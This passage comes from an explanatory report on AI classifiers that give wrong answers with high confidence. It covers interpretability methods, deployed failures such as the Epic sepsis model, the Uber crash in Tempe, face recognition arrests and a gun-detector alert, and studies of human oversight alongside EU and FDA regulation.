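2. Put those numbers into the model while it works on an older question that it answers correctly.
3. Check whether its output becomes what the comparison implies it should be.
4. Repeat this with several older questions, and use the results as a score for the new answer.

Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but it reduced the AUROC of token confidence from 79% to 63%. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 86% after the same change, and it was the best predictor of right answers in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

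This is the most direct evidence that features causing a model's answers are more dependable warning signs than its confidence. But it comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the method requires several runs per answer and knowledge of how the model does the task. On MMLU, where that knowledge is very incomplete, the method did slightly worse than confidence on ordinary questions, at 78.5% against 81.0%. A hospital is unlikely to have a description of how a model diagnoses pneumonia that is nearly as precise as the one for comparing prices.

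In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's internals as well as read them. Their method, CoCHI, works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It uses fewer than 50 questions to find heads that support wrong answers given with at least 50% confidence, and heads that don't help with right answers given with at least that confidence. It then permanently switches off the six to eight most influential heads from the two groups combined.

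The improvements over temperature scaling were mostly small. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the ECE was 0.049 instead of 0.057, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. On medical exam questions modeled on the US licensing test, it was 0.096 instead of 0.120. The benefit was smaller for confident errors, the method's main target, than for right answers given with low confidence. Ren and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to extend the method to free text.

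One of the paper's own checks casts doubt on the idea that particular heads are responsible for confident errors. Switching off only the heads that support such errors reduced accuracy on MMLU to 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and raised the ECE to 0.47. Switching off randomly chosen heads did similar damage. The model probably uses many of the same heads for its confident correct answers, in which case removing the heads is not enough to remove the errors.

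## What has happened when such systems were deployed?

Deployed classifiers have contributed to a death, wrongful arrests and the armed detention of four students, but the public record rarely shows how confident the systems were. The clearest figure in the cases below is from a gun detector that, according to a lawsuit, identified a bag of Doritos as a gun with 90% confidence. Studies that follow every patient give better evidence of how often deployed systems fail. One found that a widely used sepsis model missed most cases, while another found that AI support improved breast screening.

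### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When a score reaches a chosen threshold, staff get an alert and decide whether to order tests or antibiotics.

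In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a check of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes. These were the results:

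| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model gave an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were right. It caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). The risk of sepsis was only slightly lower among patients without an alert (5.4%) than among all patients (6.6%). Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

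Some of the missed cases may have been confident errors. Read as a percentage, a score below 6 out of 100 implies more than 94% confidence that the patient does not have sepsis, and the researchers found that the scores were poorly calibrated. The false alarms were not confident errors, because a score of 6 does not mean that sepsis is likely. The researchers counted missed cases and false alarms, not deaths, so the study does not establish how many patients the model harmed.

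The gap between the two AUCs comes partly from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore do well in Epic's test by recognizing patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, but alerting those doctors would not help them. The Michigan researchers left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit alerts to doctors and nurses. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more than two-thirds of cases.

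Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. They set the threshold in each system to catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
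|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in every system. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. But a threshold chosen for one system does not work the same way in another, and a hospital in Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, when Epic considers the scores unreliable. If the model helps none of these patients, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan rather than 60%.

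Staff would also still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours. And the test may overstate the model's accuracy, because it counts a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and then be counted as correct because of them. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably limited, since sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. They did not measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals in 95 organizations used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

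### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, even though it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

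The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past locations and from the usual goal of that category. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along the lane. The predictions failed because of how it handled a change of category:

1. The software put the woman in a category, such as "vehicle".
2. If the category stayed the same at the next measurement, the software could use her earlier locations. It then predicted that she would travel along the lane.
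3. If the category changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier locations. It usually predicted that she would stay where she was.
4. Each further change of category discarded her history again.

Suppose a person is 3 metres from the car's lane at one moment and 1.6 metres from it a second later. The two locations together show that the person will reach the lane in just over a second. The second location alone shows no movement at all. This is the record from Tempe:

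| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
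| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. By then the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

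A safety operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down toward where she had put her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing one. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

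The NTSB's timeline gives categories and predicted paths but no confidence scores, so it does not show whether the software made a confident error. The changing categories were a sign that the software could not reliably identify the object, much like disagreement within an ensemble, but it did not treat them as a warning. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. The company told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported.

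### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police use face recognition software to compare a photograph of a suspect with a database and find the most similar faces. The software has no information about where those people were at the time of the crime. In a large database, some strangers will look very similar to the suspect. If the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, police who search a million faces should expect about ten false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and also matches, a randomly chosen match has about a one in eleven chance of being the right person.

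A match can therefore be a useful lead, but in several cases police are accused of treating it as proof:

- **Kentucky:** A detective had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).
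- **Tennessee:** Officers arrested a grandmother at gunpoint in July 2025 after software linked her to a bank theft, and bank and other records later cleared her, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells such software. It puts her time in jail at four months. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, puts it at six, and reports her allegation that police in North Dakota had no other evidence.
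- **Florida:** Police in Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds, as McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes.

None of these accounts includes a score. The "100% match" recorded in the Reno casino case was probably a similarity score. These arrests show that police relied too much on a match, but not that the software reported a high probability for a wrong answer.

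### The school alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a gun detector called Omnilert, which scans security camera images, sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.:** Omnilert sends the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06:** Safety staff review the image and cancel the alert.
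- **7:17:** The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- **7:23:** The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county and school officials in November 2026. They say police pointed guns at them, handcuffed and searched them, and found nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the students allege in their complaint that the detector was 90% confident and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake before forwarding the image. If that figure is correct, this was a confident error, but no court has tested the claim.

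It is not certain what misled the detector. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that the state's inspector general for education concluded it had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The detector's mistake alone did not bring the police. The safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the video, and the inspector general found that someone doing this could overlook the cancellation.

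The detector may make many such mistakes. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the others also came with 90% confidence, the detector would seem extremely overconfident, but its usual confidence is not on record. Some alerts that required no call may also have been correct, for example if the detector spotted a police officer's gun.

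### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows that a classifier can help in a high-stakes setting. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

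An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The difference just missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000, an increase of 29%, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though this could be due to chance.

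These results apply to radiologists working with the software, not to the software alone. A radiologist still read every scan, so no patient could be cleared on a low score alone. This matters because the software misses some cancers. On past scans, the version used in the trial gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of those that appeared between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but barely changed the second.

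Radiologists also miss cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in Germany, where two radiologists read each scan, found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. To decide whether to use the software, a hospital needs to know how the results compare with those of its current method, which a randomized trial measures. A list of cancers that the software missed does not provide this comparison.

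### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, and sometimes shows how to prevent it, as the NTSB's investigation did for the discarded movement history. A failure rate also requires a count of all the failures and of all the occasions on which one could have happened:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ number of uses

Incident reports miss some failures and usually don't record how often the system was used. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* refers to over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Twelve wrongful arrests would be 1.2% of 1,000 arrests based on matches, but only 0.012% of 100,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because an innocent person may plead guilty or never learn that police used face recognition.

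Incident reports tend to include dramatic false alarms and leave out missed cases, because missed cases are much harder to notice. Everyone at Kenwood High School knew when the police arrived, but if the detector misses a gun that nobody fires, there is nothing to report. The family of a patient who dies of sepsis is unlikely to know that the hospital's software should have sent an alert.

Even when the number of uses is known, it may not help much in estimating the risk. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. With one death in that many trips, the standard 95% confidence interval for the risk of a death per trip runs from about one in 2 million to one in 9,000. Trips are also the wrong thing to count for this failure, since most of them probably did not involve anyone crossing the road in front of the car at night. Choosing this route because someone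 died there also makes the estimate too high for the other routes.

The sepsis studies could calculate rates because they included every eligible patient, whether or not anyone had complained. When checking every case would cost too much, an organization can check a random sample of the system's outputs, including those that raised no alarm. It can measure confident errors the same way if it stores the system's confidence with each answer.

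## Do human review and regulation catch confident errors?

Human reviewers catch some confident errors, but in several experiments people who saw a wrong answer from an AI system did worse than people who worked without the system. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which relies partly on human oversight. The Act's articles on oversight and accuracy do not mention calibration. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued its broadest guidance on AI medical devices only as a draft.

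### How a wrong answer affects the reviewer

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people classified 15 medical cases as cancer or benign, with and without an AI system's help. The AI was wrong on three of them:

| Case | AI confidence | People right alone | People right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI called benign | 94% | 86% | 46% |
| Benign case that the AI called cancer | 82% | 74% | 32% |
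| Benign case that the AI called cancer | 64% | 12% | 4% |
| The 12 cases the AI got right (average) | 90% | 52% | 77% |

Across all 15 cases, average accuracy was 53% for people alone, 67% for people with the AI and 80% for the AI alone. The AI's help improved accuracy overall, but for the missed cancer it reduced the share of people who answered correctly from a large majority to a minority.

A hospital that treats the reviewer as an independent check would therefore underestimate the risk. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors like the missed cancer in every 1,000 cases. Reviewers would miss 7 of them if they erred at the 14% rate of people working alone, but 27 at the 54% rate of people working with the AI. One case can't establish a general rate, but other experiments had similar results. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people working alone misclassified 7% of a set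 of ten tissue samples, while people advised by a biased AI misclassified 22%, though they still rejected most of the bad advice.

Some confident errors are also hard for people working alone. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people and the AI each got about 60% of cases right, but not the same cases. People working alone were right 61.8% of the time when the AI was wrong and unsure, but only 29.8% of the time when it was wrong and confident. The study also tested giving people more time on the cases where the AI was unsure. This makes sense when time is limited, but it leaves less time for the confident errors. The human-AI teams were right about 61% of the time, no better than people alone.

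How much a reviewer can help probably depends on why the classifier is wrong. If it mislabels a camel because the animal is standing on grass, anyone can see the mistake. But if a scan is ambiguous, a reviewer may make the same mistake as the classifier, even without seeing its answer.

### Do doctors learn from what happens to patients?

Doctors often find out what happened to their patients, so they might notice over time that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, decided whether to give each one a drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels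 were unrelated to the outcomes.

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug was useless. At the end of each experiment, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

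| Drug | AI label | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Useful | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the useful drug, the doctors' decisions helped hide the error. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would have recovered, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. The labels therefore seemed to come true, much like the radiotherapy predictions described earlier. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often under both labels.

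With the useless drug, doctors left an average of only about 7 of the 30 "high" patients untreated for comparison. Chance could mislead an individual doctor with so small a sample, but its effects should mostly cancel out across 118 doctors. Their average ratings were still far above zero.

These experiments are good evidence that a label can outweigh outcomes when doctors know little else, but weaker evidence about hospitals, where doctors have patient histories, tests and knowledge of the disease. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable for an unfamiliar disease, especially since nobody had told the doctors whether the system was validated or experimental. The AI gave labels without probabilities, so the experiments do not show how doctors respond to a stated confidence of 60% or 99%.

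A more realistic study from October 2026, *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, found both benefits and harm. Doctors used written reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right without the AI but wrong with it. Most of these cases had ambiguous wording or fell near the border between two categories.

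### When people and AI do better together

The Swedish breast screening trial shows that adding AI to human review can improve on people alone. It is harder for the combination to beat both people alone and AI alone, because the person has to know when to disagree with the AI. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases. In one task, people who received the descriptions were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. In another, the descriptions helped, but people still did worse than the AI alone. Where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, they had less to gain.

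Specific information about the AI's weaknesses may therefore help more than a general warning. Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on similar past cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. Seeing the past cases helped especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Participants did not report understanding the system any better.

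Showing doctors how often a system was right on similar past patients could help them catch confident errors. Suppose a system is 95% accurate overall and gives a diagnosis with 97% confidence, but it was right for only 12 of the 20 most similar past patients. The overall accuracy is the same for every patient, so the doctor can't use it to tell which diagnoses to doubt. The system's record on similar patients gives the doctor a reason to check this diagnosis again.

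The study is promising but does not settle how hospitals should display AI results. If each participant saw only one of the five versions, about 54 people saw each. The abstract does not describe the participants as physicians, although the paper's recommendations concern physicians. The method also needs past cases with known outcomes, and a hospital with a new scanner will have few that are truly similar. Its results depend on how the system defines "similar". If the system matched photographs mainly by background, it would compare a camel on grass with cows on grass, which the classifier has an excellent record of identifying.

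Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, tended to defer more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer is probably a better safeguard than trying to stay sceptical afterwards, although it saves less time.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors may also have a legal reason to follow the AI. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University gave more than 1,300 mock jurors two invented malpractice cases, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about the AI:

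| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

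The radiologist was wrong in every version of the experiment, so it shows a penalty only for overruling an AI that was right. A radiologist who correctly ignores a false alarm usually has nothing to defend in court. But radiologists don't know at the time of the reading whether an alarm is false, so the safest legal choice may be to order another test. Bernstein warns that this could lead to unnecessary scans, higher costs and more anxiety for patients.

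The incentive is different when the AI wrongly clears a scan. A radiologist who agrees with it faces slightly less blame than one who made the same mistake without AI, and much less if jurors know that the AI sometimes misses things. Agreeing therefore gives the radiologist some legal protection when a second look is most needed to catch a confident miss.

Hospitals and courts can change these incentives. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they knew the AI's error rate, and that double-checking the AI's results could also reduce a doctor's legal risk. The evidence on double-checking comes from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up in which 282 participants read about a hypothetical case the team had used before. Real juries hear expert witnesses and cross-examination, so the percentages may not carry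 over to trials.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, but they do not apply yet. An amendment adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

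Medical devices belong to the later group. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove them from the high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 on the amendment kept them in. But the amendment lets the Commission limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

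European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a form that allows the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or stop the system

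These powers are necessary, but the experiments suggest they are not enough. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study could ignore every label. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The 2026 amendment also weakened a related duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

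For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That could prevent some wrongful arrests, but EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police and border control. Two people who compare the same pair of similar faces may also make the same mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their accuracy must be stated in the instructions. The article does not mention calibration or confidence, though it allows for "other relevant performance metrics". If providers state only an overall accuracy figure, users will get the kind of information that did not improve decisions in Gurney and colleagues' study.

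### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not binding. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the guidance encourages developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices after release for problems such as drift, a gradual change in performance. This summarized list does not include calibration. An earlier FDA agenda placed the final version among its lower priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

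The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers only changes that a maker plans in advance and submits for review with the device. A maker could perhaps use such a plan to recalibrate a device for each new hospital. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

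Here is how the two sets of provisions compare:

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | FDA draft, in Hogan Lovells' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Not mentioned | Not listed |
| Testing at new sites | No explicit requirement, but performance must stay consistent | Representative populations, which is not the same as every new site |
| Monitoring after release | Overseers must be able to monitor the system; a separate chapter of the Act covers monitoring after release | Encouraged, including for drift |
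| Binding | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |

### Which confident errors could still pass?

An overconfident device can pass a test that reports only accuracy. Suppose two devices are each right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, but one averages 95% confidence and the other 99%. Their reported accuracy would be identical, but the second device would make 500 errors when its average confidence implies 100.

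Testing on representative populations can reveal errors in groups that the data identifies, such as older patients. It could easily miss errors in patients with collapsed lungs and no chest drain, because few datasets label drains. A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass if the shortcut works at every test site. The pneumonia model that learned to recognize hospitals scored highest on pooled data from the same hospitals that supplied its training data.

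Harmful self-fulfilling predictions could pass too. Article 15 addresses feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release. The radiotherapy model could change which patients get treatment without continuing to learn.

Monitoring after release offers the best chance of finding errors that earlier tests missed, but it requires the correct answers for a large enough sample of cases. Suppose that, at a new hospital, 3% of the answers a device gives at 99% confidence are wrong instead of 1%. If staff check 100 of these answers, there is about a one in five chance that they will find no more than the one error expected from a well-calibrated device. If they check 1,000, they should find about 30 errors instead of 10.

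Few hospitals will check that many cases alone, so pooling results across hospitals would help, provided that each hospital's results remain visible. In December 2026, Yesil reported in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA, which has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, had no central system for tracking how they perform in use but had signed a contract to build one.
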